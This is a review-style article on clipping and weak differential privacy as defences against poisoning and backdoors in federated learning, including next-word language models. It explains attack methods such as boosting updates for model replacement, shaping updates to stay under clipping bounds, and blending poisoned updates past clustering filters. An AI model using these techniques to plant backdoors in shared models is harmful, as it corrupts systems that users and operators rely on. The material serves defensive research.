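# Weak differential privacy as a defence against poisoning in distributed learning

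## Background: poisoning, clipping and differential privacy

Weak differential privacy is a defence against sabotage in distributed machine learning. A server that trains a model from many participants' contributions shortens any contribution that is too long, averages them all, and adds a little random noise. The shortening and the noise come from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a computation can reveal about any one person. In the weak version, the noise is meant to make the model harder to corrupt and is usually too small to give a useful privacy guarantee.

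The usual setting is federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stay on the phones or in the institutions that hold them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Its motivating examples were photo collections and phone keyboards, where the data are private and differ from user to user.

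### One round of federated averaging

The server picks a random cohort of n clients from a larger population and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) written w. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes and ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between the client's parameters and w is its update, written Δ. The client sends the update to the server and keeps the data. The server then averages the updates, with more weight for clients that hold more data, and adds the result to the model:

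w′ = w + η · (d₁Δ₁ + … + dₙΔₙ) / (d₁ + … + dₙ)

Here d₁ is the number of training examples on client 1, and so on, and η is a server learning rate that scales the step. If all clients hold equally many examples and η is 1, this shrinks to the plain average:

w′ = w + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) / n

The next round starts from w′ with a fresh cohort. Cohort sizes vary widely. The backdoor experiments in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) drew 30 clients per round from 3,383 writers of handwritten digits. The paper estimates that a realistic phone deployment would have ten million clients or more, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 in each round.

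A client's update can reveal a lot about its data. In a simple text model that counts words, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no individual update. This protects honest clients' privacy, but Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that it also prevents the server from detecting an anomalous update or tracing it to its sender. Even a server that could see every update would have trouble identifying malicious ones, because honest clients' updates also differ a lot when their data does.

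### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting a model through its training. In data poisoning, the attacker changes training examples or their labels and lets the normal training software run on them. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client and can send any update. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since poisoned data reach the server only as an altered update. It is less clear how much of model poisoning an attacker could imitate with data alone. In one word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that 8 compromised clients sending crafted updates achieved the same effect as 400 clients with poisoned data.

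A poisoning attack can be untargeted, meant to make the model bad at everything, or it can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker who wants an image classifier to label green cars as birds trains their copy of the model on pictures of green cars labelled "bird". They mix in ordinary pictures with correct labels so that the model still recognises red cars, trucks and real birds. If the finished model then labels 90 out of 100 green cars as birds, the attack success rate is 90%. The main-task accuracy, measured on ordinary test pictures, hardly changes because few of those pictures show green cars. An operator who monitors only main-task accuracy will therefore miss the backdoor, although they would notice an untargeted attack.

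"Backdoor" also has a narrower meaning. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, use it for attacks that need a trigger in the input at test time, such as a small pattern of pixels. The green cars need no trigger, since nobody has to alter the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this kind of attack a semantic backdoor and consider it the stronger kind. Researchers in federated learning use "backdoor" for both.

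### Boosting one update

Plain averaging does not limit how far one bad update can move the result. In an average of thirty updates, each counts for a thirtieth, but a bad update can be arbitrarily large.

Say the attacker has trained a backdoored model v and would like the server to end up with it. An ordinary client would send v − w, and the average would shrink that to (v − w)/n. So the attacker multiplies the update by n before sending it. The server then computes

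w′ = w + [n(v − w) + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ] / n = v + (Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

and the new model is the attacker's model plus the honest clients' average contribution. Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel, so w′ lies close to v. (With a server learning rate other than 1, the boost factor is n/η.) Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, studied this kind of boosting by a single malicious client, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the result model replacement.

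In a hypothetical cohort of 30 clients, 29 are honest and each sends an update of length 1, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The remaining client is an attacker that wants to move the model a distance of 2. An update of length 2 would move the average by only 2/30, or about 0.07. If the attacker multiplies that update by 30, it has length 60 and moves the average by the full 2. The honest clients together can move the average by at most 29/30, or about 0.97, and only if all their updates point in exactly the same direction, which they never do.

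Bagdasaryan and colleagues reported that a single attacker, selected in a single round, could reach a 100% attack success rate with model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes this attack as highly effective but less realistic in deployed systems, because the attacker must strike when the model is near convergence. It describes an attack in which several malicious clients submit backdoored updates over many rounds as more plausible. The difference matters a lot when judging a defence, because an attacker who works over many rounds has much less need for an update with a conspicuously large norm.

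### Clipping

The obvious answer to boosting is to limit length. The server fixes a clipping bound S and scales every longer update down to it:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, S/‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update. An update shorter than S passes unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and loses its excess length. After clipping, no client can move the average by more than S/n.

In the example above, let S be 1. Clipping leaves the honest updates unchanged but shrinks the attacker's update from length 60 to length 1, so it moves the average by 1/30, or about 0.03, instead of 2. Boosting the update beyond length 1 no longer helps. To move the model by 2, the attacker would now need a place in 60 cohorts, pushing in the same direction each time, while the honest clients did nothing to push back. A single compromised phone in a network of ten million will not get 60 chances, but a compromised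 client in a consortium of hospitals would, because the same few clients may take part in every round. If c clients in a cohort collude, their joint limit is c·S/n. Clipping therefore restores the protection that averaging seemed to offer against a single client, but it does not limit how many clients collude.

The cap of S/n also depends on the server giving every client equal weight. If the weights follow the amount of data that each client claims to hold, a malicious client can gain influence by overstating its data. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) puts a ceiling on each client's weight, which limits the influence a client can gain this way.

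A low clipping bound S limits an attacker's influence but also shrinks honest updates, which biases the average. Raising S reduces that bias but lets the attacker submit larger updates. McMahan and colleagues tune S by experiment. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, set it in each round to the median length of the updates received, so about half of them are clipped.

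A server could discard updates that exceed the bound instead of shortening them. Sun and colleagues argue that the two methods have the same effect against a strong attacker, because an attacker who knows the bound will always send an update just inside it.

### Differential privacy and the noise multiplier

Differential privacy started as a rule for answering questions about databases of personal records, and it applies equally to training a model. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give the definition in its standard form. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

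P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability that the trained model falls in any given set of models by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. Someone who sees only the trained model will therefore have difficulty telling whether the record was in the training data.

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities can differ by about 10%, at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 10 by a factor of about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple statistics, while values up to 10 are accepted in deep learning. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes δ as roughly the small probability that the e^ε bound does not hold. The value of δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records, because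 the definition permits a procedure that exposes each record with probability δ. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, such a procedure would expose one record on average.

Differential privacy limits how much any one participant's data can shift the outcome, even if that data is poisoned. This is why researchers considered it as a defence against poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues note this connection, but also that the added noise can help an attacker hide a manipulated update.

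The most common way to get the guarantee is the Gaussian mechanism: compute the quantity, then add normally distributed noise to every entry. How much noise depends on the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the quantity. A plain average of updates has no finite sensitivity, as the boosting attack shows. Clipping supplies one. If a record means everything that one client contributes, and the server always divides by the same n, the sensitivity is S/n. The step that caps the attacker is thus the same step that makes a privacy guarantee possible. The server's full rule becomes

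w′ = w + [clip(Δ₁) + … + clip(Δₙ)] / n + noise

where the noise on each parameter has standard deviation σ. What counts for privacy is the size of σ compared with the most that one client can do:

z = σ ÷ (S/n) = σn/S

This ratio z is the noise multiplier. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical formula that Ponomareva and colleagues quote requires z to be at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. If δ is one in 100,000 and ε is close to 1, the minimum z is about 4.8.

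For the cohort of 30 with S = 1, this requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.16 on each parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the total noise would then have a length of around 160, while the average update has a length of at most 1, so the model would learn almost nothing. Tighter calculations of the privacy loss and random selection of clients reduce the noise needed, but the main remedy is a larger cohort, because σ can fall as n grows while z stays the same.

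McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model with S = 15, σ = 0.003 and an average of n = 5,000 users a round, which gives z = 1. With 763,430 users in the dataset, the whole training run satisfied (4.6, 10⁻⁹)-differential privacy, and the model matched the non-private accuracy of 17.5% at about 60 times the computation. With the same S and σ but only 30 users a round, z would be 0.006. A small σ can therefore give a respectable guarantee or almost none, depending on S and n.

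Geyer and colleagues found the same effect on handwritten digits with ε fixed at 8. Their private models reached 78% accuracy with 100 clients, 92% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000, compared with 97% for a non-private model trained by 100 clients. Training with 100 clients used up the privacy budget after 11 rounds.

Papers differ in two conventions, which makes them harder to compare. Geyer and colleagues write σ for the quantity written z here, since they add noise of size σS to the sum of the updates and divide afterwards. Some authors define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one. A replacement can change the average by 2S/n, because an update of length S can be swapped for one of the same length in the opposite direction. The same ε is therefore a guarantee about twice as strong under this definition.

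### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

The arrangement described so far, in which the server adds noise after averaging, is called central differential privacy. In local differential privacy, each client adds noise before it sends anything. Either form can protect everything that one client contributes (a client-level guarantee) or a single training example (a record-level guarantee). McMahan and colleagues wanted client-level protection for their keyboard model because a person may type the same sensitive phrase many times, and hiding any one occurrence would help little. A record-level guarantee also extends to groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows.

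*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared the two most common pairings. In the central version, the server clips whole updates and adds noise to the aggregate, which gives client-level protection. Clients must trust the server with their individual updates and trust it to clip and add noise correctly. The guarantee then holds against everyone who sees only the resulting models, including other clients. In the local version, each client clips the gradient of every training example and adds noise as it trains, which gives record-level protection. Each client relies on its own software, rather than the server, to add the noise.

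Defence against poisoning reverses the usual trust problem, because the server needs protection from the clients. If the server applies clipping and noise, they affect every client's update, but if they run on the clients, an attacker with full control of a device can leave both out. A central scheme must also be made compatible with secure aggregation, since a server that sees only the sum of the updates cannot clip them individually. Sun and colleagues suggest that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates lie within the bound, but leave efficient ways of doing so to further research.

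### Why "weak"

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tried client-level differential privacy against their own attack, and found that it helped in part but reduced accuracy on the main task. Sun and colleagues used the same two steps, clipping and adding noise, but explained that "our goal is not privacy, but instead preventing attacks". They remarked that reasonable differential privacy needs a relatively large amount of noise, so they chose an amount that was enough to hold the attack down in their experiments, and called the result "weak" differential privacy. They left open the problem of how to choose S and the noise in general.

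Weak differential privacy, as Sun and colleagues use the term, sets no target for ε. Naseri and colleagues consider that it does not protect privacy at all, mainly because it adds noise in every round without tracking the total privacy loss. The name has caused some confusion because "weak" suggests a modest guarantee, such as ε = 20 where one would prefer 2. Ponomareva and colleagues use the word in that sense when they recommend training with even a weak but finite guarantee.

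Researchers still test clipping with very little noise, and sometimes describe it more carefully. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies backdoors in federated language models where the server itself is the attacker. It tested clipping at 5 with a noise multiplier of 0.0001, the largest at which training stayed stable. Multipliers of 0.0005 and 0.001 did substantial damage. The paper describes its setting as a light-noise perturbation and not as a practical differential-privacy defence, which seems right.

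The term "differential privacy" is so often used loosely outside research that the American standards institute NIST has issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations make sense of vendors' claims. A claim of differential privacy means little without its ε and δ, the unit it protects and the point at which noise is added.

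Weak differential privacy combines clipping with noise and takes its name from privacy research, so a good result on one point is easily mistaken for a good result on another. Three questions need separate answers: whether the defence works, whether the noise contributes, and whether the clients gain any privacy. The attack success rate with and without the defence, at a main-task accuracy that a user would accept, shows whether it works. Only a comparison between clipping alone and clipping plus noise, at the same bound S, shows whether the noise contributes. A fall in the attack success rate is not evidence of privacy, which has to be calculated from the noise multiplier, the share of clients sampled and the number of rounds, or tested by trying to extract information about the clients from the trained model.

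## Federated experiments with clipping and small noise

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2018, with discouraging results. They trained a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters on Reddit posts, treating each Reddit user as a client and using 1,000 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a given sentence with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The attacker trained a backdoored model without constraints, then scaled the update to fit the clipping bound, which the server sends to every client.

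The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round, or 50 out of 1,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the clipping bound with the noise fixed at 0.01, and then varied the noise with the bound fixed at 15. Low bounds and strong noise stopped the backdoor but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. With the bound at 15 and the noise at 0.1, the attack success rate was still 25%.

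Noise of 0.1 is fairly strong for a cohort of that size. If the figure is a standard deviation on the plain average, the noise multiplier is 0.1 × 1,000 / 15, or about 6.7, while McMahan and colleagues trained their private language model with a multiplier of 1. The test also involved 50 colluding clients, and a guarantee about any one client is much weaker for 50 of them.

Clipping weakened the attack more than noise did. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attack needs a model some distance from the current one, and clipping limits that distance directly. The distance needed depends on the backdoor. They measured the length of the boosted update for several variants of the pasta sentence. Teaching the model to end it with "delicious" took an update of length 53, while the rarer word "palatable" took 90 and the common word "amazing" took 37. Changing the trigger from "is" to the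 rarer "tastes" reduced the length for "delicious" to 27. In the experiments with a bound of 15, five of the ten backdoor sentences needed longer updates than the bound allowed. An attacker who would accept any backdoor can therefore choose one that needs a small update.

### A loose bound and a little noise

A year later, Sun and colleagues reported a much better result for the defence. Each client held roughly 100 digit images from one EMNIST writer, and the model was a small convolutional network. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s, but only the 7s written by certain people. The main experiments targeted 30 writers, with about 300 images between them. Honest clients were allowed to hold some of the same 7s with the correct label, which could partly undo the attack.

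In the tests of the defence, every cohort of 30 included one compromised client. To average one place per cohort under random selection, an attacker would need to control about 3.3% of all clients, which is some 112 of the 3,383 writers, or 330,000 phones in a network of ten million. Sun and colleagues also tried 0.33%, which puts a compromised client in one round out of ten, and the backdoor was much less effective. They concluded that the attack weakens once the compromised share falls below 1%. It also weakened as they targeted more writers, because the model then had more exceptions to learn.

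Their attacker knew the clipping bound. After each stretch of training on the backdoor, the attacker pulled the model back to within a fixed distance of the current shared model, so that the update would not exceed the bound after boosting. With a bound of 3 and a boost factor of 30, the update could have length at most 0.1 before boosting.

The attack succeeded when Sun and colleagues clipped updates to a norm of 10, but mostly failed when they lowered the bound to 3. The lower bound hardly changed main-task accuracy because 90% of the honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds, so clipping left nearly all of them unchanged. It was effective against this attacker, who needed to send larger updates than the honest clients did.

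Sun and colleagues tested noise at a clipping bound of 5, where clipping alone did not stop the attack. Adding Gaussian noise of 0.025 to every parameter lowered the attack success rate further, with little harm to the main task. The comparison is fair because the bound is the same with and without noise, and it is the original evidence for weak differential privacy. But a bound of 5 was too loose, and lowering it to 3 would have made the noise unnecessary. They do not report what noise adds at 3, where clipping alone left little of the attack to remove.

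It is also unclear how much noise was used. The text gives 0.025 as the variance, while the plot label gives it as σ. If it is the variance, the standard deviation is about 0.16, roughly six times the value on the plot. This makes little difference to the claim that noise helped, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment or calculate the privacy it gave.

The 2018 and 2019 results conflict less than they seem to. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 50 attackers in one round, on a task where honest clients had little opportunity to correct the backdoor. Word embeddings made up 94% of their model's weights, and a client updates only the embeddings of words in its own data, so a backdoor on a rare phrase can persist for a long time. Sun and colleagues used one attacker per round, on a digit task where honest clients' data could include the correct labels. Given these differences,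 it is not surprising that a mild defence was enough in Sun and colleagues' experiments but not in Bagdasaryan and colleagues'.

### The same defences on four datasets

Naseri and colleagues repeated the comparison on EMNIST and extended it to three other datasets. They also trained with a stated privacy guarantee, which Sun and colleagues had not done. Their EMNIST setting had 2,400 clients, with 24 in each round. The backdoor differed from the misread 7s in that the attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of an image white and labelled the image 0.

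The other tasks were as follows:

- CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. There were 100 clients, 10 per round, and the attacker wanted red cars labelled as cats.
- Reddit comments, with 51,548 clients and about 10 per round. The attacker wanted to choose the last word of three sentences about London.
- Sentiment140, a set of tweets from 660,120 accounts, with about 100 per round. The attacker wanted any tweet containing "I feel great" classified as negative.

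In every round, one client was the attacker and used model replacement. Training ran for 300 rounds, and the figures are averages over five runs. The table gives the results and the clipping bounds, which for the privacy runs come from the paper's appendix. The three Reddit figures correspond to the three sentences. In the local runs, the bound applies to each training example's gradient, so it cannot be compared with the bounds in the other rows.

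| Dataset | Defence | Bound | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | None | – | 88% | 92% |
| | Clipping | 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| | Clipping | 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| | Clipping + noise 0.025 | 5 | 16% | about 90% |
| | Central, ε = 3 | 3 | 6% | 78% |
| | Central, ε = 8 | 5 | 38% | 83% |
| | Local, ε = 3 | 5 (per example) | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| | Local, ε = 7.5 | 5 (per example) | 47% | 82% |
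| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 90% | 84% |
| | Clipping | 10 | 26% | no loss reported |
| | Clipping + noise 0.012 | 10 | 14% | little loss reported |
| | Central, ε = 2.8 | 10 | 8% | 78% |
| | Central, ε = 6 | 15 | 48% | 82% |
| | Local, ε = 2.5 | 10 (per example) | 10% | 67% |
| | Local, ε = 7 | 10 (per example) | 43% | 79% |
| Reddit | None | – | 83%, 78%, 81% | 19% |
| | Clipping | 10 | 62%, 60%, 70% | 20% |
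| | Clipping + noise 0.015 | 10 | 57%, 55%, 60% | 17% |
| | Central, ε = 1.2 | 10 | 40%, 39%, 50% | 16% |
| | Local, ε = 1.7 | 5 (per example) | 45%, 43%, 55% | 15% |
| Sentiment140 | None | – | 95% | 80% |
| | Clipping | 15 | 43% | no loss reported |
| | Clipping + noise 0.01 | 15 | 35% | not stated |
| | Central, ε = 2.2 | 10 | 15% | 55% |
| | Local, ε = 1.9 | 5 (per example) | 20% | 58% |

(For local privacy on EMNIST at ε = 3, the paper gives the main-task accuracy as 62% in one place and 69% in another.)

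Naseri and colleagues conclude that local and central differential privacy both defend against backdoors better than clipping or weak noise, though with varying losses of accuracy. Their summary for EMNIST reports a backdoor accuracy of 6% with central privacy, 37% with clipping and 16% with weak noise. However, the 37% comes from clipping at 5, while the central privacy run clipped at 3. Clipping alone at 3 gave a backdoor accuracy of 7% and a main-task accuracy of about 90%, compared with 78% under central privacy. On this dataset, the privacy guarantee therefore reduced main-task accuracy by about 12 points, while the one-point drop in backdoor accuracy is too small to count as a difference.

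Likewise, the tighter clipping bound explains the apparent benefit of a smaller ε at least as well as the added noise does. With central privacy, the attack reached 6% at ε = 3 and 38% at ε = 8, but the run at ε = 8 used a looser bound of 5, where clipping alone gave 37%. The result at ε = 3 was also within a percentage point of clipping alone at the same bound.

If noise adds nothing at a bound of 5, it is unclear why weak noise brought the attack down to 16%. The central run should have had much more noise. With a multiplier of 1, a bound of 5 and 24 clients, the formula σ = zS/n gives a noise level of 0.21, about eight times the 0.025 of the weak defence. The central run's lower main-task accuracy (83%, compared with about 90%) also suggests more noise, yet the backdoor was more successful in that run.

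Naseri and colleagues do not explain this result, and their description of the noise does not resolve it. They describe the server as adding the weak noise to each update, but averaging would then shrink it to about 0.005, making the result even harder to explain. For the central noise, the printed algorithm divides by the sampling rate, where the usual formula divides by the number of clients. Taken literally, that would add noise of 500 to every parameter and make any model useless, so the code must have done something else. Neither the 16% nor the 38% should be relied on much until someone reruns this comparison with the noise clearly specified.

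The evidence for adding noise is stronger on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 10, the attack success rate fell from 26% under clipping alone to 14% with weak noise and 8% with central privacy at ε = 2.8. On Reddit, also with a bound of 10, weak noise lowered the rate for each sentence by 5 to 10 points, and central privacy lowered it by another 10 to 17. On Sentiment140 with a bound of 15, weak noise lowered the rate by 8 points. In all four datasets, weak noise reduced attack success further than clipping alone at the same bound.

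The loss of accuracy varied. On Reddit, the model originally predicted only 20% of words correctly, so a drop of three percentage points removed about a seventh of its accuracy.

The local runs also isolate the effect of the noise, because on EMNIST and CIFAR-10 the two privacy levels used the same bound. On EMNIST, cutting the noise from 0.8 to 0.1 raised the attack success rate from 10% to 47%. On CIFAR-10, cutting it from 0.5 to 0.01 raised the attack success rate from 10% to 43% and the main-task accuracy from 67% to 79%. Enough noise therefore suppresses a backdoor, but it also suppresses much ordinary learning. These runs cannot distinguish a specific effect on the backdoor from the model learning less of everything.

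If clipping at some bound leaves too much of the attack, an operator can add noise or lower the bound, and should choose whichever reduces accuracy less. On EMNIST, the only dataset with results for clipping alone at two bounds, lowering the bound from 5 to 3 reduced the attack from 37% to 7%, while adding noise at 5 reduced it to 16%. The other three datasets have results for only one bound without noise, so it is unknown whether, for example, a bound of 7 on CIFAR-10 would have matched the 14% achieved with noise at 10, or would have hurt honest clients too much.

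### More attackers in each round

In a second set of runs, Naseri and colleagues increased the number of attackers. For EMNIST they used 100 clients with 2,400 images each, and all 100 took part in every round. This setup is closer to a consortium of institutions than to a network of phones.

With 50 attackers and no defence, the attack success rate on EMNIST was 98%. Clipping at 5 reduced it to 47%, and adding weak noise reduced it to 42%. Main-task accuracy fell from 96% without a defence to 91% with clipping and 84% with added noise, so the noise reduced accuracy more than it reduced attack success. On CIFAR-10, also with 50 attackers, the attack success rate fell from 85% without a defence to 68% with clipping and 60% with added noise, while main-task accuracy fell from 86% to 78% and then 75%.

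Clipping was unlikely to work well here. With a bound of 5, 50 colluding clients out of 100 can move the average by up to 2.5, whereas the single attacker among 24 in the earlier runs could move it by about 0.2. Noise of a fixed size that masks a shift of 0.2 will do much less to mask one twelve times as large.

On Reddit, a much smaller share of compromised clients was enough to weaken the defence. With 5% of clients compromised, clipping lowered the figures for the three sentences from 76%, 79% and 82% to 57%, 56% and 63%. Adding noise lowered each by another 3 or 4 percentage points.

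Central differential privacy did better, but again reduced main-task accuracy. With 10 attackers out of 100 on EMNIST, training at ε = 3 cut the attack success rate from 67% to 20% and main-task accuracy from 98% to 82%. With the same number of attackers on CIFAR-10, training at ε = 2.8 cut the attack success rate from 58% to 30%, and main-task accuracy was 79%.

The undefended runs also show that an operator can learn little about an attack by monitoring accuracy on the main task. With 90 attackers out of 100, the EMNIST model still classified about 88% of ordinary images correctly and the CIFAR-10 model about 78%.

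### Attackers who leave out the noise

All the local-privacy results so far assume that attackers clip and add noise like everyone else. This assumption is reasonable for data poisoning but not for model replacement, in which the attacker writes their own update.

Naseri and colleagues therefore tested local differential privacy again with attackers who skipped the privacy step. The backdoor attack was more successful than with no defence. Honest clients still added noise, and with 30 attackers out of 100, main-task accuracy fell from about 96% to 76% on EMNIST and from about 90% to 73% on CIFAR-10. When the 30 attackers on EMNIST had applied the privacy step, the same defence had cut their success rate from 97% to 35%.

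Their explanation is that clipping and noise restrict the solutions an honest client can reach during its own training, while an attacker who skips both steps can search freely and so has more influence on the average. The server in this version also doesn't clip updates, so this attacker's update can be any length.

Local clipping and noise make honest clients' updates shorter and noisier but leave the attacker's unchanged, which increases the attacker's relative influence. This is a serious objection to using local noise as a defence against poisoning. The server could remove part of that advantage by clipping every incoming update, but the local scheme was meant to leave that work to clients.

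### FLAME: removing suspects before adding noise

Sun and colleagues had left open how to choose the clipping bound and the amount of noise. In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) tried to answer that question and to avoid the accuracy loss from noise strong enough to remove a backdoor. They proposed removing the most harmful updates first, so that a small amount of noise could deal with the rest.

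In each round, the FLAME server goes through three steps. It first computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models. This distance depends on the angle between the models and not on their length, so boosting an update does not change the result. A clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for one dense group containing more than half of the clients, and the server drops everything outside that group as an outlier. Earlier defences sorted updates into two clusters and discarded the smaller. An attacker could defeat them by planting several backdoors at once, or by sending some very different updates as decoys. HDBSCAN has no fixed number of clusters, so neither trick works as well.

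Next comes clipping, with a bound that changes from round to round:

Sₜ = median(‖Δ₁‖, …, ‖Δₙ‖)

The median is computed from the lengths of all the updates, including the rejected ones. As long as more than half of the clients are honest, an attacker cannot push it above the length of the longest honest update. Honest updates get shorter as training goes on, so the bound falls too. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not use the median because it greatly reduced accuracy in their experiments, but Nguyen and colleagues report almost no loss.

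After averaging the surviving updates, the server adds noise in proportion to the bound:

σ = λ · Sₜ, where λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

If the median length is 2 and λ is 0.001, each parameter gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Against an attack that trains the backdoor to stay close to honest updates, FLAME reduced the attack success rate to zero on Reddit, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of network traffic from smart-home devices. Main-task accuracy stayed within half a point of training without any attack. Clipping and noise without clustering left the attack success rate at 14% on Reddit, zero on CIFAR-10 and 15% on the network data, but reduced main-task accuracy from 92% to 79% on CIFAR-10 and from 100% to 82% on the network data.

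#### The argument for the noise

Nguyen and colleagues present the noise formula as a theorem, which states that a model with enough differential privacy has no backdoors. They apply the definition of differential privacy to a clean dataset and one that contains the backdoor examples. They reason that if training is about equally likely to produce any given model from either dataset, the model trained on the poisoned data should behave like the one trained on clean data, without the backdoor.

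To derive a formula, they need to know how much a backdoor could change each client's model, but the server cannot see the data it would need to measure this. They assume that this sensitivity grows with the length of the update and use the clipping bound in place of the sensitivity. They show this relationship for a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For neural networks they rely on experiments, and they acknowledge that a proof remains an open problem even when all the data is in one place.

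The bigger difficulty is the size of ε. The argument needs it to be small, because only then are the clean and poisoned datasets nearly indistinguishable, but the experiments used 395 for the network data, 3,705 for image classification and 4,191 for word prediction. Even ε = 395 imposes effectively no constraint, since it allows the probability of an outcome to differ between the two datasets by a factor of e³⁹⁵, a number with 172 digits. The classical formula for λ is also valid only for ε below 1.

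So the theorem does not explain why FLAME works. FLAME scales the noise to the length of a typical update, with a constant λ that happened to do well in these experiments. This is a sensible rule of thumb rather than a proven bound on the noise needed to remove a backdoor. It may still be useful, and it is more than Sun and colleagues had offered.

#### What the ablations show

One experiment measured how much noise FLAME needed to remove every backdoor with different parts of the defence switched on. It used the network data, and 40 of the 100 clients were attackers.

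| Noise level σ | Noise only: attack / main task | Clustering and noise | Clustering, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 80.5% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% / 66.7% | 0% / 66.7% | 0% / 100% |
| 0.10 | 0% / 54.2% | 0% / 66.1% | 0% / 87.6% |

Noise alone had to reach 0.10 before the backdoor disappeared, by which point the model had lost nearly half its accuracy. With clustering, noise of 0.01 was enough. Nguyen and colleagues take this as confirmation that clustering and clipping reduce the noise required. The result is consistent with that, but the experiment doesn't include results for zero noise. Noise of 0.01 had no effect on the attack by itself, and adding clustering removed the attack completely, which suggests that clustering alone was responsible.

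The reported figures for the clustering step support that suspicion for two of the three datasets. On Reddit and the network data, every update that passed the filter was benign, so the noise had no poisoned updates left to counteract.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, about 14% of the updates that passed the filter were malicious, but the attack success rate was still zero. When Nguyen and colleagues made the clients' image data as different from one another as possible, the filter missed the poisoned updates, but the backdoor still failed and main-task accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point.

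In the clearest case, the attackers tried to blend in. Eighty of the 200 clients were attackers, and each poisoned a random share of its data, between 5% and 20%, so that their updates filled the gap between honest and malicious ones. With clustering alone, the attack success rate was 100%. The full defence, which added clipping and noise, reduced it to zero, although it still identified very few of the attackers. Nguyen and colleagues credit the noise, but clipping achieved so much by itself in the earlier experiments that it could be responsible for most or all of the improvement.

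They varied λ separately, on images and on network data, and found that more noise lowered both the attack success rate and the main-task accuracy. Noise therefore probably contributes to the defence, but it is unclear how much it adds at the very small λ they chose, once a good clipping bound is in place.

Choosing the settings well mattered at least as much as having the right components. On the network data, a fixed clipping bound of 0.5 stopped the attack but reduced main-task accuracy to zero, while a fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed every time once at least 35% of an attacker's training data was poisoned. Setting the bound by a moving median avoided both problems. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a cruder combination of FLAME's components on CIFAR-10, with a simpler clustering method, a fixed bound of 1 and fixed noise of 0.01. The attack still succeeded 52% of the time and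 main-task accuracy was only 60%, compared with 0% and 90% for FLAME.

FLAME also depends on an honest majority. It failed when more than half of the clients were malicious, because the attackers then formed the dense group that it looks for.

### How many attackers is realistic

Forty attackers among 100 clients is a severe test. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that tests like this have misled the field. Many papers let the attacker control up to a quarter of all clients, and some defences are designed to withstand half. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach a quarter.

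Shejwalkar and colleagues retested attacks against defences with fractions of malicious clients they considered practical, 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The attacks were untargeted, meaning they aimed to make the model worse in general. For model poisoning, the attacker trained the model to raise its error on good data, then scaled the update to get past the defence. The table shows the accuracy of three models under plain averaging, with no defence.

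| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They describe this as highly robust. That is fair for data poisoning, but the model-poisoning column is less reassuring, because one client in ten thousand caused a loss of 10 points on FEMNIST, which is a lot for an operator to accept.

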